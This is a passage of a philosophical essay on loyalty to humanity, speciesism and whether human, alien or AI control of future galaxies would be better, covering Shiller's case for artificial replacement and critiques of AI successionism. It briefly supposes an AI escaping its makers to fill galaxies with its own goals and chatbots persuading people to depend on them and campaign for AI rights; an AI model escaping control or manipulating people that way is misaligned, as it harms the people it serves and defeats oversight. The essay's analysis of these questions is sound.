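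In the last version of the story, the aliens decide that humans can't be reformed and that this part of the universe will never improve until humans are gone. Williams says that his opponents might agree, though he doesn't claim they would have to. If they hesitated, he says, then by their own standards they couldn't rule out that their reluctance was just another self-serving prejudice. He thinks the only question left at that point is "Which side are you on?"

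Singer answered that he was on the side that does what is right. Grau reports that Singer thought it far-fetched that a fair-minded judge could ever find no alternative to removing humanity, but held that if there were none, people should reject the instinct to stand by their own tribe. Savulescu suggested that self-interest might make it rational to resist, even if morality required people to give up their lives. Grau objects that this changes the subject, since Williams was asking whether his opponents could justify resistance morally.

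People with impartial views can still resist the aliens if they believe in rights. An impartial surgeon who won't kill one patient to save five can also hold that humans may defend themselves against anyone who would kill them for the general good. Jeff McMahan (2005), another of Williams's critics, provides part of the basis for this answer in *Our Fellow Creatures*, where he holds that the fundamental reasons not to kill an individual come from that individual's own properties, not from its group. A right against having one's mind altered without permission would also justify resisting the milder aliens, at least until human prejudices led people to violate the aliens' rights. So only consequentialists have to choose between loyalty and collaboration.

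Appeals to rights and to loyalty lead to different conclusions if the roles are reversed. Suppose humans were the wise and far-sighted species, and proposed to remove a quarrelsome people from a nearby star because the region would be happier without them. Anyone who would have resisted the aliens on grounds of rights must also defend the quarrelsome people, but loyalty to humanity gives no reason to do so. Rights seem the better guide here, but they protect only people and what is already theirs. If aliens settled an empty galaxy that no human had ever visited, they would violate nobody's rights. A human who wanted the galaxy for humans, even though aliens would use it just as well, would have to appeal to loyalty.

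### How much a shared species matters

McMahan agrees that some relationships, such as being someone's parent, give people agent-relative reasons, but belonging to the same race does not. Most people now think that racial loyalty does great harm. He places belonging to the same species between these two, close to race. Two humans on opposite sides of the world have no personal relationship, and they need not share any values, since some people with severe cognitive impairments can't share the values of other humans. He argues that all humans are connected only by genealogy, genetics or the capacity to interbreed, and he can't see why that should matter in itself. He allows that loyalty to humans may have some good effects, such as extra care for the most vulnerable people, but thinks that these are outweighed by what animals suffer when people treat them mainly as means to human ends.

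Savulescu also thinks that species membership is arbitrary. He imagines discovering that half of the human population is made of silicon instead of carbon. He says people probably wouldn't be much bothered, so species can't be what they care about. Grau replies that the word "human" had moral significance long before anyone knew about chromosomes, and that its everyday meaning doesn't depend on a genetic code. Most people would just say that some humans had turned out to be made of silicon.

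Grau draws on Cora Diamond, a philosopher influenced by Wittgenstein, who pointed out that people don't eat their dead. A corpse can't suffer or reason, so a theory based only on an individual's capacities can't easily explain why eating the dead would be wrong. The obvious explanation is that the corpse is human. In a passage Grau quotes, McMahan accepts that his own view has difficulty justifying practices such as not eating the dead, but asks whether this counts against the view or the practices.

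Diamond's example shows that the idea of a human being affects what people think they may do, but it is less clear how it would help anyone decide between a living human and a living alien, because putting one first doesn't disrespect the other. Grau says only that being human can be morally relevant. He doesn't try to say when or how much, and he accepts that a non-human could sometimes have equal or higher moral status. His reply to Savulescu also makes the boundary of humanity less definite. If the silicon people count as human because they have always lived as humans do, biology isn't essential, which matters for uploaded people and artificial successors. Aliens who evolved on a distant planet and have never shared a life with humans would still be outsiders.

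Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016), in *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, return to the burning building to test how strong the tie might be. They first suppose that everyone inside is permanently unconscious, and find the case for mobilising every possible resource much weaker. Next they suppose that the rescuer has time to save only one of two occupants, a permanently unconscious human or a kind alien with all the capacities of a person. They think the rescuer must save the alien. Finally, they replace the unconscious human with an ordinary one, and suggest that the rescuer may then choose the human.

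Their tentative explanation is that humans share only with one another the history in which they developed the capacities that make them persons. This looks more promising than shared chromosomes. But they think it gives only a weak reason to favour humans, which might apply only after people have met their stricter duties to persons of every species. If loyalty only broke ties, a loyal human would choose human control of a galaxy over equally good alien control, but not over alien control that was even slightly better. Loyalty would then have too small an effect on r to measure.

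In *Bernard Williams*, a memoir of his old doctoral supervisor, McMahan observes that special relationships strengthen reasons to help but don't weaken reasons not to harm others. A father has a much stronger reason to help his daughter than to help a stranger, but his reason not to kill the stranger is about as strong as his reason not to kill her. By this reasoning, loyalty to our species might justify humans in claiming an empty galaxy ahead of an alien species, but not in driving the aliens out of a galaxy where they already lived.

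### Kagan's alternative: favouring persons

Many people who seem to favour humans may in fact favour persons, meaning beings who are self-conscious and at least minimally rational. The philosopher Shelly Kagan had long accepted Singer's charge of speciesism, but came to doubt it while teaching Singer's work. *The Moral Significance of Animal Suffering*, the Oxford Uehiro Centre's report of one of his lectures, gives his example of Superman, who comes from another planet and belongs to another species. Nobody thinks Superman matters less for that reason.

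The Superman example shows that a non-human person can count fully, but it doesn't explain why most people also give special weight to humans who will never be persons, such as someone born with very severe brain damage. In *What's Wrong with Speciesism*, Kagan (2015) proposes modal personism to cover these cases. A modal person is a being who isn't a person and can't become one, but could have been one. Kagan suggests that a modal person's interests count for more than those of an animal with the same mental capacities, though he isn't confident that the view can be adequately defended.

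In *On 'Modal Personism'*, McMahan argues against giving moral weight to the fact that a being could have been a person. If that matters, he argues, it should matter at least as much that a being still could become one. But then the interests of a mature foetus might count for more than those of a severely impaired adult, which most people would find hard to accept. And if inserting some genes into a dog would gradually increase its intelligence until it became a person, the dog would be a potential person too, and the view would no longer distinguish humans from other animals.

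McMahan makes a similar objection to philosophers who say that every human has a high moral status because humans are typically rational. He imagines that everyone is born sinful and deserves punishment, except one woman whom God created without sin. A just God would surely judge her by what she was like, not by what is typical of humans. If so, it is hard to see why anyone should have a higher status because of abilities that only other members of their species have.

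Kagan also defends outright speciesists against the charge of prejudice. Director reports his view that people are prejudiced when they hold a belief on evidence they wouldn't normally find good enough. Someone who trusts moral intuitions in general, and has the intuition that humans count for more, isn't prejudiced in this sense. Director finds that this argument has persuaded few of Kagan's opponents, and offers another. Able, informed and sincere philosophers disagree about speciesism, so those who recognise one another as such can't reasonably accuse one another of prejudice. This argument may clear the philosophers of prejudice, but it gives nobody a reason to think that human interests count for more.

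The case of Superman matters more for comparing galaxies than the disputed cases about impaired humans do. If alien persons count as much as human persons, a galaxy full of them is not less valuable because they aren't human. Creatures that aren't persons, however, may count for less. Suppose the contented creatures on the seabed have no self-awareness, and a galaxy of them would contain twice as much happiness as a human one. If their happiness counts for a quarter as much as that of persons, r is 2 × 0.25 = 0.5. A self-aware alien who accepted the same weights would get the same figure, so this is a view about which lives count for more, not a form of loyalty to one's species.

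### Permission to favour one's own

Pugh and colleagues describe a man who can save either his brother or two strangers from drowning. Most people think he is allowed to save his brother. He doesn't have to believe that his brother's life is worth more than two other lives, and he would expect a lifeguard who knew none of them to save the two strangers.

Loyalty to humanity can work the same way. Suppose aliens would do twice as much good with an empty galaxy as humans would. A loyal human might accept that r is 2 and still think she may try to secure the galaxy for humans. Her loyalty affects what she may do, but not how much good she thinks would result. There must also be some limit to how much good she may give up for her own side. Few people would let a city drown to save a brother, and the difference in value between two uses of a galaxy could be far larger than the loss of a city.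 She could also choose not to use her permission, just as a man could nobly save the two strangers.

Another human might go further and say that a human galaxy is worth more to him than an alien one containing equally good lives. His loyalty would lower r. This is closer to what Williams meant when he said that humans are more important "to us". It differs from the claim that human lives are better, which aliens would also have reason to accept if it were true.

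### Present people and future galaxies

The people in Williams's burning building already exist, and they will die if nobody helps them. Loyalty to eight billion existing people is a reason to protect them from extinction and to leave them room to live as they choose. Showing that the inhabitants of a galaxy ten million light years away should be human requires a further argument. If aliens settle that galaxy, no living person loses a home. Some humans who might have existed never will, but the same would be true of some aliens if humans settled it first.

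A person can be loyal to humanity without wanting there to be more humans, just as a citizen can risk her life for her compatriots without wanting there to be ten times as many of them. The philosopher G. A. Cohen held that people have reason to keep valuable things that already exist, even when they could replace them with something better. He applied this to humanity, which he thought worth preserving partly because "they are us". Pugh and colleagues illustrate his view with the Great Pyramid, which people might refuse to knock down even to build a finer one on the same site. But someone who wanted to keep the Great Pyramid needn't want more copies of it.

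Besides the survival of everyone now alive, most people want humanity to have a future, with grandchildren and new languages. Williams saw value in loyalties that give a life its particular character, and a way of life can hardly keep its character once nobody is left to live it. This gives loyal people a reason to care about humans who don't exist yet. But humanity could survive for a very long time, and develop an enormous variety of cultures, in a small part of one galaxy.

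### Loyalties that can be satisfied and loyalties that can't

Whether loyalty has much effect on r therefore depends on whether a small share of the available resources would be enough to satisfy it. Suppose there are 1,000 empty galaxies, and each would contain 100 units of flourishing whoever controlled it. Assume for now that human control would fill a galaxy with humans, and that foreign control would fill it with other creatures. An impartial person would then set r at 1 for every galaxy. Three people who are loyal to humanity add different bonuses for human galaxies:

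- Ana wants humanity to have one secure galaxy. She adds 900 for the first human galaxy and nothing for any other.
- Ben always wants more human galaxies, but each one matters less to him than the one before. He adds 900 for the first, 450 for the second, 300 for the third and, in general, 900 ÷ n for the nth.
- Carla counts every human life ten times as much as an equally good foreign life. She adds 900 for each human galaxy, however many there are already.

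If humans acquire the galaxies one at a time, the value of r for each further galaxy is as follows:

| | 1st galaxy | 9th galaxy | 900th galaxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ben | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| Carla | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Ana, Ben and Carla all want humanity to have at least one galaxy, and would strongly object if aliens or an unaligned AI took all 1,000. Once humanity has one, Ana doesn't mind who gets the other 999. Ben always wants humanity to have more, but he is almost as impartial as Ana about most of the 999. Carla is the only one whose loyalty makes her see foreign control as a poor outcome in every galaxy.

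Ana's loyalty isn't necessarily weaker than Carla's. She might add 9,900,000 to the value of the first human galaxy because she cares about humanity's survival more than anything else. If the choice were between humans having all 1,000 galaxies and having none, human control would be worth 10,000,000 to her and foreign control 100,000, so r would be 0.01. But once the first galaxy was safe, she would still set r at 1 for each of the other 999. An average r over all the galaxies would hide this difference. Since she would value those 999 galaxies equally under human or foreign control, she would lose very little by compromising with an impartial person.

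Carla's figure is the impartial one divided by ten. If aliens would do three times as much good as humans, she would set r at 0.3, and she would prefer alien control only if they would do more than ten times as much good. Her rule has an odd effect on galaxies full of misery, where r is negative. If the impartial figure were −0.5, hers would be −0.05, so a galaxy of tormented aliens would trouble her less, relative to the value she places on human control, than it would trouble an impartial person. She could avoid this by discounting alien happiness but not alien suffering, though she would need to explain why being human should matter only for happiness.

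Carla's bonus also depends on who lives in a galaxy, not on who runs it. If an AI controlled a galaxy where one in ten of the equally happy inhabitants were human, she would value it at 90 + (10 × 10) = 190, compared with 1,000 for an all-human galaxy, and r would be 0.19. If humanity chose artificial minds as its successors and filled its galaxies with them, Carla would add no bonus unless she counted them as human, and r would go back to 1. So someone who cares about the human species in the strict sense can't assume that human control would be good for it.

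Most familiar kinds of loyalty are more like Ana's or Ben's than Carla's. A mother usually wants her children to be safe and happy, not to have as many children as possible. Williams's examples are about people in danger and a way of life under threat, and a loyal person could be satisfied once both were secure. Carla's position requires combining extra weight for human lives with the total view, on which each further human life adds as much as the last. Williams's argument doesn't require that combination, and he would have had little reason to accept it, since he rejected utilitarianism.

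Ana might still want more than one galaxy for safety. If a hostile AI controlled the other 999, it could probably take hers at any time, so she would have good reason to resist its expansion. She wouldn't have that reason if her neighbours were peaceful or too far away ever to reach her galaxy.

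## Minds descended from humanity

Carla's loyalty extends to artificial minds only if she thinks of them as human. Another loyal person might care more about descent from humanity than about membership of the human species. This person wants the future to belong to humanity's descendants, whatever their bodies are made of. Those descendants could include an AI that humans built and then lost control of, but not aliens, however much she liked them.

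On this view, r can differ between two kinds of foreign control. If an AI escaped its makers and filled a galaxy with happy machines, someone who saw the AI as humanity's descendant might set r higher than for aliens who built the same machines. Whether she has good reason to do so depends on what makes one being the descendant of another, and on why that should matter.

### Possible links between generations

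Genes are the most familiar link, but people don't seem to care very much about the survival of their own. In a blog post about the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, Crocker (2021) writes that he would be almost as interested in how people fare many centuries from now if he learned that none of them were his descendants, though he doesn't know how most people would answer. Someone could still care about human genes in general, but aliens could preserve those by keeping a trillion copies of the human genome in a freezer, and it's hard to see why anyone would hope for that.

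An uploaded mind is a computer copy of a person's brain. It remembers that person's childhood and carries on with her plans. Philosophers call this link psychological continuity, and it is closer than the genetic link between a parent and a child. But it doesn't connect one generation to the next, because children don't inherit their parents' memories.

Culture passes from parents to children, and to anyone else who takes it up. A violinist in Seoul can inherit Bach's musical tradition without having German ancestors. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2019), Scheffler thinks that people who take part in a tradition can see themselves as "custodians" of its values for the future.

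A mind can also be linked to humanity by having been made by humans. In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, Danaher calls a thing artificial if human skill produced it, directly or indirectly. This includes a robot built by another robot, such as the daughter that the android Data makes in *Star Trek*. It also includes coffee cups, which are not regarded as heirs, so Danaher requires artificial offspring to be like humans in how they perceive the world and what they care about.

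Resemblance in values isn't a form of descent, since unrelated minds can have similar values. Anyone who appeals to it must also say which humans the heirs should resemble. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, doubt that human preferences are the right target for AI, and point out that some humans are sociopaths and sadists. An AI that shared those people's values would still have human values.

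### Three civilizations

These links usually occur together, so it is hard to tell which of them people care about. Three imaginary civilizations separate them: an alien society that happens to duplicate ours, a species descended from us whose values are wholly strange, and an AI that learned from human writing but pursues goals no human holds.

| | Duplicate aliens | Strange descendants | AI formed from human writing |
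|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited human genes | No | Yes | No |
| Continues the mind of a particular person | No | No | No |
| Received human culture | No | Only traces | Yes |
| Humans made it | No | Yes, by having children | Yes |
| Shares human values | Yes | No | No |

If ancestry matters only as evidence of shared values, it should stop mattering once we know what the values are. Suppose a galaxy is worth 100 to Dan if its controllers share his values and 10 if they don't. He thinks that humanity's descendants have a 70% chance of sharing them, and that unrelated aliens have a 20% chance. He therefore expects 73 from the descendants and 28 from the aliens. Elsa agrees with all of this but also values descent for its own sake, and adds 50 for any galaxy that descendants control. The value of r for alien control then changes as they learn more:

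| | Values unknown | Both share their values | Only the aliens share their values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dan | 0.38 | 1 | 10 |
| Elsa | 0.23 | 0.67 | 1.67 |

Before they know anyone's values, Dan and Elsa both favour humanity's descendants, but for different reasons. Dan uses descent only as evidence of a civilization's likely values, so it stops mattering to him once he knows what those values are. Elsa cares about descent itself, and still prefers descendants when both civilizations have the values she hoped for.

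The duplicate civilization is the best test of whether to side with her. By coincidence, its planet has had exactly the same history as Earth, including its own Homer and Beatles. If humanity died out and these people settled our galaxy, nothing in the galaxy would be worse than if our grandchildren had settled it. Yet they would owe nothing to us and remember nobody who lived here. A woman who had spent forty years on a dictionary might be glad that her double's students would finish an identical one, but her own would remain unfinished. Crocker discusses the idea that future generations are a succession of groups, each connected by time and cause to the ones before and after; the duplicates have no causal connection to us.

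This does seem to be a loss, but mainly to the people of Earth, whose work would come to nothing. It also has little to do with ancestry. If the duplicates found Earth's libraries and continued the unfinished dictionary, they would become heirs of a sort without having any human ancestors.

Suppose people edit their children's genes, the children edit theirs, and after a million years the result is a species that cares only about stacking basalt into columns. It has no friendships and no interest in where it came from. These creatures would still be our descendants, and no child along the way would have differed much from its parents. If they suffered, we would have a reason to help them, as we would with aliens, but it's hard to find any further reason to want them to have the galaxy. Parents often stay loyal to a son whose beliefs they find bizarre, but they know him, and nobody alive today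 will know these descendants.

The AI is a harder case because it received so much from us. Suppose engineers trained it on everything people have written and then put it to work in customer support. It can explain why a widow keeps her husband's coat, but its goal is to maximize the number of requests marked "resolved", and it would fill a galaxy with machines that open and close requests.

Matthew Barnett argues in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* that AIs trained on human data will probably share our broad moral concepts, even if they don't share our exact preferences. In *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, he concludes that he would be happy to grant them some control of the future, as he would with human children who don't share his exact values.

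Minds can share a concept without sharing a value, however. A confidence trickster, for example, understands trust very well but exploits it. One commenter on Barnett's essay proposed a toy model in which a million possible sets of values all use humanity's moral concepts, and humans and AIs each hold a random selection of them. If each selection contains 1,000 sets with equal influence, and yours is among the human ones, the chance that the AIs also hold it is 1 in 1,000. On average, your values would guide a thousandth of all resources if humans controlled them and a millionth if AIs did. The model is too harsh, because it ignores values that are similar to yours and because training on human writing isn't a random draw, but it shows that shared moral concepts are weak evidence of shared values.

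The example of the support AI also shows that handing on a culture requires an heir who both receives it and cares about it. If the AI kept every poem on file only because it had no reason to delete them, it would not be a custodian of the culture.

### Why people want humanity to continue

*The Afterlife* (Scheffler, 2012) gives the most developed account of why people care about those who will come after them. Scheffler uses "afterlife" to mean the lives of other people after one's own death. *After the Meteor Strike*, in the London Review of Books, describes his two main thought experiments. In one, you will live a normal life, but you know that a meteor will destroy all human life thirty days after you die. In the other, which he takes from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, humanity has become infertile.

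Scheffler predicts that people in either situation would feel "profound dismay" and that many of their projects would cease to matter to them. The infertility case is more revealing because nobody in it dies early. If people would still sink into apathy and despair, they must be troubled by the absence of later generations, people they would never have met. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Death and the Afterlife* draws the surprising conclusion that the survival of strangers does more to make things matter to us than any belief in our own life after death.

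Danaher finds several concerns behind these reactions. People care about events they will never experience. They want the things they value to last, so a cancer researcher would lose heart if nobody would be left to need a cure. They also care about what happens to people in general, not only to their own families. In a later book, *Why worry about future generations?*, Scheffler (2018) argues that some of our strongest reasons to care about humanity's future come from such attachments. He groups them as reasons of love, interest, valuation and reciprocity, and gives beneficence a smaller role.

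The argument rests on a prediction about how people would feel, and the main evidence for it is a novel and the reader's own imagination. Danaher admits that anyone who doesn't share the reaction is unlikely to be moved by the rest of his argument. He notes that Susan Wolf and Harry Frankfurt, in their replies to Scheffler, stressed sources of meaning that don't depend on posterity, such as a swim on a hot day. Another critic, Mark Johnston, complained that Scheffler makes life resemble a Ponzi scheme, in which each generation depends on the next to give its own life meaning. Since humanity will presumably end some day, the scheme would have to collapse. Danaher replies that trouble for some distant generation needn't make every earlier life meaningless. This seems right, because the cancer researcher's work can have meaning as long as there are some patients to benefit, even if humanity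 eventually ends.

On Scheffler's account, people want heirs who are connected to them and who care about some of the same things. If a doctor in the infertile world learned that duplicate humans were thriving in another galaxy, she might feel less desolate about the universe, but her research would still reach no one. Strange descendants could receive it but would have no use for it, and the AI would store it with the poems. Ancestry provides the connection, and the case of the duplicates shows why shared values can't entirely replace it.

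Could artificial heirs both care for the last people and carry on human pursuits? Blumenthal-Barby's *The Importance of the Collective Afterlife for Human Values* summarises Scheffler's claim as being about humanity living on after our own deaths, and Danaher takes Scheffler to mean human beings. A robot that only brought the last old man his soup would be a poor substitute. It would solve the practical problem of growing old in an empty world, but it wouldn't try to finish his work or write songs of its own.

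Danaher thinks that our heirs could differ from us a great deal biologically. In his view, future beings sustain meaning by living roughly as we do, with similar projects and values, and by being willing to build on our knowledge and art. Robots could do that, and he thinks they might do it more reliably than children, since they would be less prone to disease and so less likely to leave the work unfinished. He allows that people could have both kinds of offspring. His argument is about making present lives more meaningful, and he doesn't claim that anyone has an overriding duty to build such robots.

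A critic might object that thinking and valuing as humans do depends on having a human body. Danaher replies that robots could have bodies too, and that the desire for knowledge or art has little to do with our susceptibility to disease. His reply to doubts about consciousness is less convincing. He says that we can only infer other people's feelings from their behaviour, and should treat artificial offspring the same way. But we also know that other people have the same kind of brain as we do, and got it in the same way. An artificial child might cry only because engineers trained it on recordings of crying. Ancestry is evidence of an inner life as well as of values, and we would not have that evidence for artificial heirs.

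### Welcoming artificial successors

The roboticist Hans Moravec gave this hope its best-known name in his book *Mind Children*. He was less alarmed than others by the prospect of superior machines because he considered them our progeny and "ourselves in more potent form" (quoted in Kulveit, 2025, *The Memetics of AI Successionism*). The AI researcher Richard Sutton also compares AIs to children, whom parents guide and teach but who eventually become their own beings.

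"Ourselves" and "progeny" suggest different links, though. A woman with a failing body might go on living if she were uploaded, but not if a company merely built a clever machine. In *The AI Apocalypse*, a critical essay on Moravec and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, Thelot (2026) describes their dream as one in which technology frees the mind from its material limits. That prospect is attractive to the person whose mind would be freed, but someone who hears only that a different mind will be free needs another reason to welcome it.

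Joe Carlsmith's essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI* discusses an argument by the economist Robin Hanson that relies on these strange descendants. Hanson accuses people who worry about AI of treating AIs as outsiders and of wanting too much control over the values that will steer the future. They say that AIs shouldn't have power because their values will be too different from ours. He replies that, by default, the values of future humans may be just as different. Someone who would happily leave the galaxy to the basalt stackers has no obvious reason to refuse it to an equally strange machine, though she could also decide that she doesn't want either of them to have it.

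Hanson's reply also affects r. If humanity's descendants are likely to drift into stacking basalt, the baseline is lower and foreign control looks better by comparison. Carlsmith adds that humans already differ a good deal from one another. If they took their values to extremes, one kind of utilitarian would fill the universe with bliss and another would prefer to leave it empty. If small differences in values can ruin a future, the futures most of us would create might be as bad as paperclips by one another's values. But Carlsmith thinks a great many people would create futures far better than one full of paperclips.

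The most careful argument for replacing humanity comes from the philosopher Derek Shiller. Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, assumes that people will learn to build minds with every morally relevant trait of natural ones, including consciousness and the capacity for love. He also assumes that it will be comparatively easy to leave out human failings such as cruelty and ageing. His argument then runs roughly as follows:

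- We should greatly improve the well-being of future generations when we can do so at comparatively low cost to ourselves, even if this changes who will exist.
- Artificial creatures could have much better lives than humans, and use resources more efficiently.
- So once we can make such creatures, we should let humanity die out and give them the resources.

Shiller supports the opening principle by comparing it with the widely accepted principle that we shouldn't enrich ourselves when future generations would lose far more than we gain. But if we burn more coal, different couples meet and different children are born, so the people who later suffer from climate change would not otherwise have existed. We can't say that they would have been better off if we hadn't burned it. If burning the coal is still wrong, that must be because it leads to a future with lower well-being, whoever lives in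 it. Shiller argues that it is then hard to explain why we have a reason to avoid a worse future but none to bring about a better one.

The replacement he proposes would be gradual and voluntary. People could choose to make each generation smaller than the last, and nobody would be killed or stopped from having children. The final humans would have their artificial progeny for company. He calls replacement the good and decent thing to do, but leaves open whether it is a duty.

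Shiller answers several objections. Some people think that imperfections give a life depth. He replies that designers could add the imperfections that do this, and that evolution is unlikely to have produced exactly the right amount of misery. Others would rather improve humans than replace them. He expects starting from scratch to be easier, and thinks that even perfected humans would need a lot of food and space. Others value humans for the sake of diversity. He replies that artificial minds could vary far more than people do, and that a few small human communities could remain.

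Although Shiller writes about progeny, the argument does not depend on the machines being descended from us. By the same reasoning, we should leave the Earth to aliens if they had better lives than ours and needed less land. The argument is impartial, and someone who cares about the human line can accept its conclusion only if she counts the machines as part of that line.

The argument also depends on present people suffering little, and Scheffler's infertile world is relevant here. The humans who died out in comfort would know that they were the last. This might not trouble them much if artificial heirs could carry on what people value, but if Scheffler's prediction holds and such heirs don't satisfy people, the result would be nearly universal despair. Shiller says the last generation need not feel anguish, but he offers little evidence about how it would feel. This problem doesn't arise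 in empty galaxies, so his reasons are much stronger there than they are for letting humans on Earth die out.

### Children and corporations

Shiller's creatures have the traits that their makers chose for them. If humanity chose those traits after enough thought, a galaxy full of such creatures would be under humanity's control. An argument for them does not support an AI that escapes from a laboratory with whatever goals its training happened to produce. Kulveit thinks that supporters of succession often argue that some succession might one day be desirable, and then speak as though they had defended the kinds of succession likely to happen if nobody prevents them.

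Comparing AI to children makes it easy to accept letting AI grow into its own kind of being, but parents can do this with their children because they have good evidence about how children turn out. A child is born with a human brain, so affection and teaching work on feelings that are already there. Nobody knows whether the same upbringing would work on a machine.

Christiano's comparison of AIs to corporations undermines the reassurance of comparing them to children. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* quotes a passage in which he considers the two comparisons equally accurate, though he says neither is remotely accurate. He doesn't claim that AI will behave like a company, but he asks readers to imagine an automated PepsiCo that spreads through the universe, maximizing profit or some garbled remnant of it. Humans make corporations, staff them and supply all their culture, so if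 that were enough to make something humanity's heir, PepsiCo would already be one.

He also worried that developers could make an AI extremely good at seeming sympathetic. Such a corporate machine might seem more human than humans, and anyone who doubted it would look heartless. Similarly, Kulveit notes that some existing chatbots have already persuaded people to depend on them emotionally and to campaign for AI rights. He warns against mistaking progress in persuasion for progress in moral philosophy.

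Most of Kulveit's essay explains why people might find succession attractive whether or not it is a good idea. Many people who build AI know the arguments that it could be disastrous, but they also want to think of themselves as good. Others feel sad that machines will make their skills obsolete, or want to be on the winning side. A story in which AI is humanity's worthy heir relieves these tensions, so he expects such stories to spread. His explanation is plausible, but he offers no measurements to support it, and he recognises that it doesn't show the stories are false. Opposition to succession could also have causes unrelated to its merits. Shiller suspects that attachment to our own species biases us against replacement, just as attachment to a sex or race has biased people before.

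Kulveit objects directly to replacing humanity in an appendix. Humans could become much wiser, individually and together, and would then be better placed to decide whether to hand over control. Nobody yet understands consciousness or value well enough to be sure what replacement would destroy, and the mistake might be permanent. Most people want their children to inherit the future, so replacement would probably require force or trickery. He adds that extinction would betray the ancestors who struggled to get us here. This seems his weakest objection, since many of those ancestors would also have seen most of modern life as a betrayal.

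Supporters of succession have also said that we have little choice. Kulveit quotes *The future of AI is already written*, in which Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil say that people can only hasten the technological revolution or wait for others to start it. Kulveit reads this as part of the case for succession, though the quoted sentence doesn't mention replacing humanity. Even if the revolution is inevitable, that wouldn't make the result any better or determine which machines people build.

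Some defenders want much less than total replacement. In the discussion of *Alignment and succession*, a post critical of the idea, one commenter imagines an improved forest. He would be elated for it to exist somewhere and would let it replace some poorer forests, but not every forest on Earth, because variety has value too. Barnett likewise speaks of granting AIs some control. Partial control fits the comparison with children better than a complete handover does. Grown children usually inherit a house in a town where neighbours and courts can restrain them if they turn out badly, but an AI that inherited every galaxy would have no such restraints.

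## Judging by one's own reflective values

Some people who think about the far future judge it by their reflective values, the ones they would hold after more learning and thought, rather than by their current values. They do this because whether humanity's heirs have turned out badly depends on the standard used, and people's standards change. Parents may be appalled when their daughter leaves medicine to play the trumpet, but be glad of it ten years later. Someone judging a galaxy full of strange minds by current values could make the same mistake on a far larger scale.

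Judging by one's own reflective values need not be selfish, because a person's values can be about things other than that person. A man can hope, for example, that his neighbour's roses will win a prize. Reflective values may likewise include concern for the happiness of strangers, shrimp and creatures on planets that no human will ever see.

Suppose Farah would, after enough thought, care only about pleasure and pain, whoever felt them. Her figure for r would match that of a hedonist who holds the impartial view, but they would explain it differently. If they saw a galaxy full of monuments that brought no one joy, the hedonist would think the builders were mistaken about what is good, while Farah would think only that they cared about something else.

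### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known version of this standard comes from Yudkowsky, who in 2004 imagined a team of programmers able to give an extremely powerful AI any goal. If they chose the values of their own time, they would be like ancient Greeks imposing Greek morals on all later generations. He proposed that they instead have the AI pursue humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, which he describes as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and were more like the people we want to be.

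Volition is what people want. Extrapolating it means correcting for ignorance and haste, so a woman who orders the mushroom soup without knowing that it will make her ill doesn't want the soup in the relevant sense. "Coherent" restricts the AI to wishes that people would share after this correction. If half of them would want the Moon turned into a park and half would want it left alone, the AI gets no instruction from them about the Moon.

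Yudkowsky thinks the programmers should extrapolate the wishes of every living human, weighted equally, rather than only their own. Carlsmith lists some of Yudkowsky's reasons, including fairness, not being a jerk, and acting as you would want others to act if they had built the AI instead. Some supporters expect the choice to make little difference, because they think a decent person would, on reflection, want everyone else included and would need only a tiny part of the universe to satisfy her selfish desires.

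Nobody can yet carry out the proposed procedure for finding out what people would value, so anyone who uses it to judge a galaxy has to guess where reflection would lead. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that Yudkowsky founded, imagines humans trading with a race of crystals that have no feelings but do have a long history and a very odd culture. He finds it plausible that humans would, on reflection, prefer that universe to one in which they never met any aliens, even though they would control less of it. A hedonist would see no value in the crystals except for whatever pleasure they gave the humans.

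### Cosmopolitanism as a human value

Soares hopes for a future that people today would find unrecognizably alien, with new kinds of minds in silicon and descendants whose goals would baffle him. Yet he expects a galaxy run by a randomly chosen alien species to be much worse than one run by humanity. Critics find this inconsistent because they think a cosmopolitan, meaning someone open to strange beings and ways of life, should not prefer human values to alien ones.

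Soares replies that cosmopolitanism doesn't mean being indifferent between all goals or taking an average of them. A cosmopolitan should be happier to hear that a friendly, varied and sentient species will fill a galaxy than to hear that a paperclip maximizer will. Soares adds that if explorers found a region overrun by something that looks vaguely like life but clearly isn't sentient, they could keep some of it in museums and clean up the rest.

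He also thinks cosmopolitan values are complicated. The simple-sounding principle "Let all creatures flourish in their own way" leaves open which things count as creatures, what flourishing is for a mind unlike any on Earth, and what to do when one species flourishes by eating another. People rarely notice how many such questions they have already answered, because most of the people they deal with would answer them similarly.

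Finally, humans can hold cosmopolitan values even if no one else does. Like Williams, Soares denies that there is a cosmic standpoint from which to judge values. If a pile of sand on a distant planet happened to spell out a set of values in Morse code, humans would have no reason to adopt them. Even people who call present human values flawed rely on a standard that humans can recognise. Williams used the absence of a cosmic standpoint to defend loyalty to humans, but Soares uses it to defend a concern for everyone that doesn't depend on everyone sharing it.

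Soares imagines a species of ant-people who care nothing for humans. They would gladly kill humans and lay eggs in the corpses, and only a treaty backed by force stops them. Humans might be fond of them anyway, and make cartoons in which cute ant-people learn about friendship. Then the ant-people prepare to annihilate the Fuzzies, a small species without advanced technology that lives on a planet inside ant territory. Soares thinks humans should bargain for the Fuzzies rather than go to war, because war wastes resources. But he doesn't think humans should care any less about the Fuzzies as a compromise with the ant-people's values.

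The example shows the difference between compromising on what to do and compromising on what to value. A person might accept a treaty that saves only half of the Fuzzies, if nothing better is available, and still think that the deaths of the other half are a disaster. Someone who simply averaged everyone's preferences couldn't say that, because with a trillion ant-people and a million Fuzzies, the average might favour annihilation.

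Soares's view is impartial about welfare, since it counts the Fuzzies fully, but parochial about the standard of value, which is our own. The ant-people could take the same position in reverse, saying that their concern for eggs is written in them, that no higher authority condemns it, and that humans in control of a galaxy would waste nearly all of it. As with other agent-relative standards, each side could give the other's control a very low r, and neither would be mistaken.

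### The fragility of value

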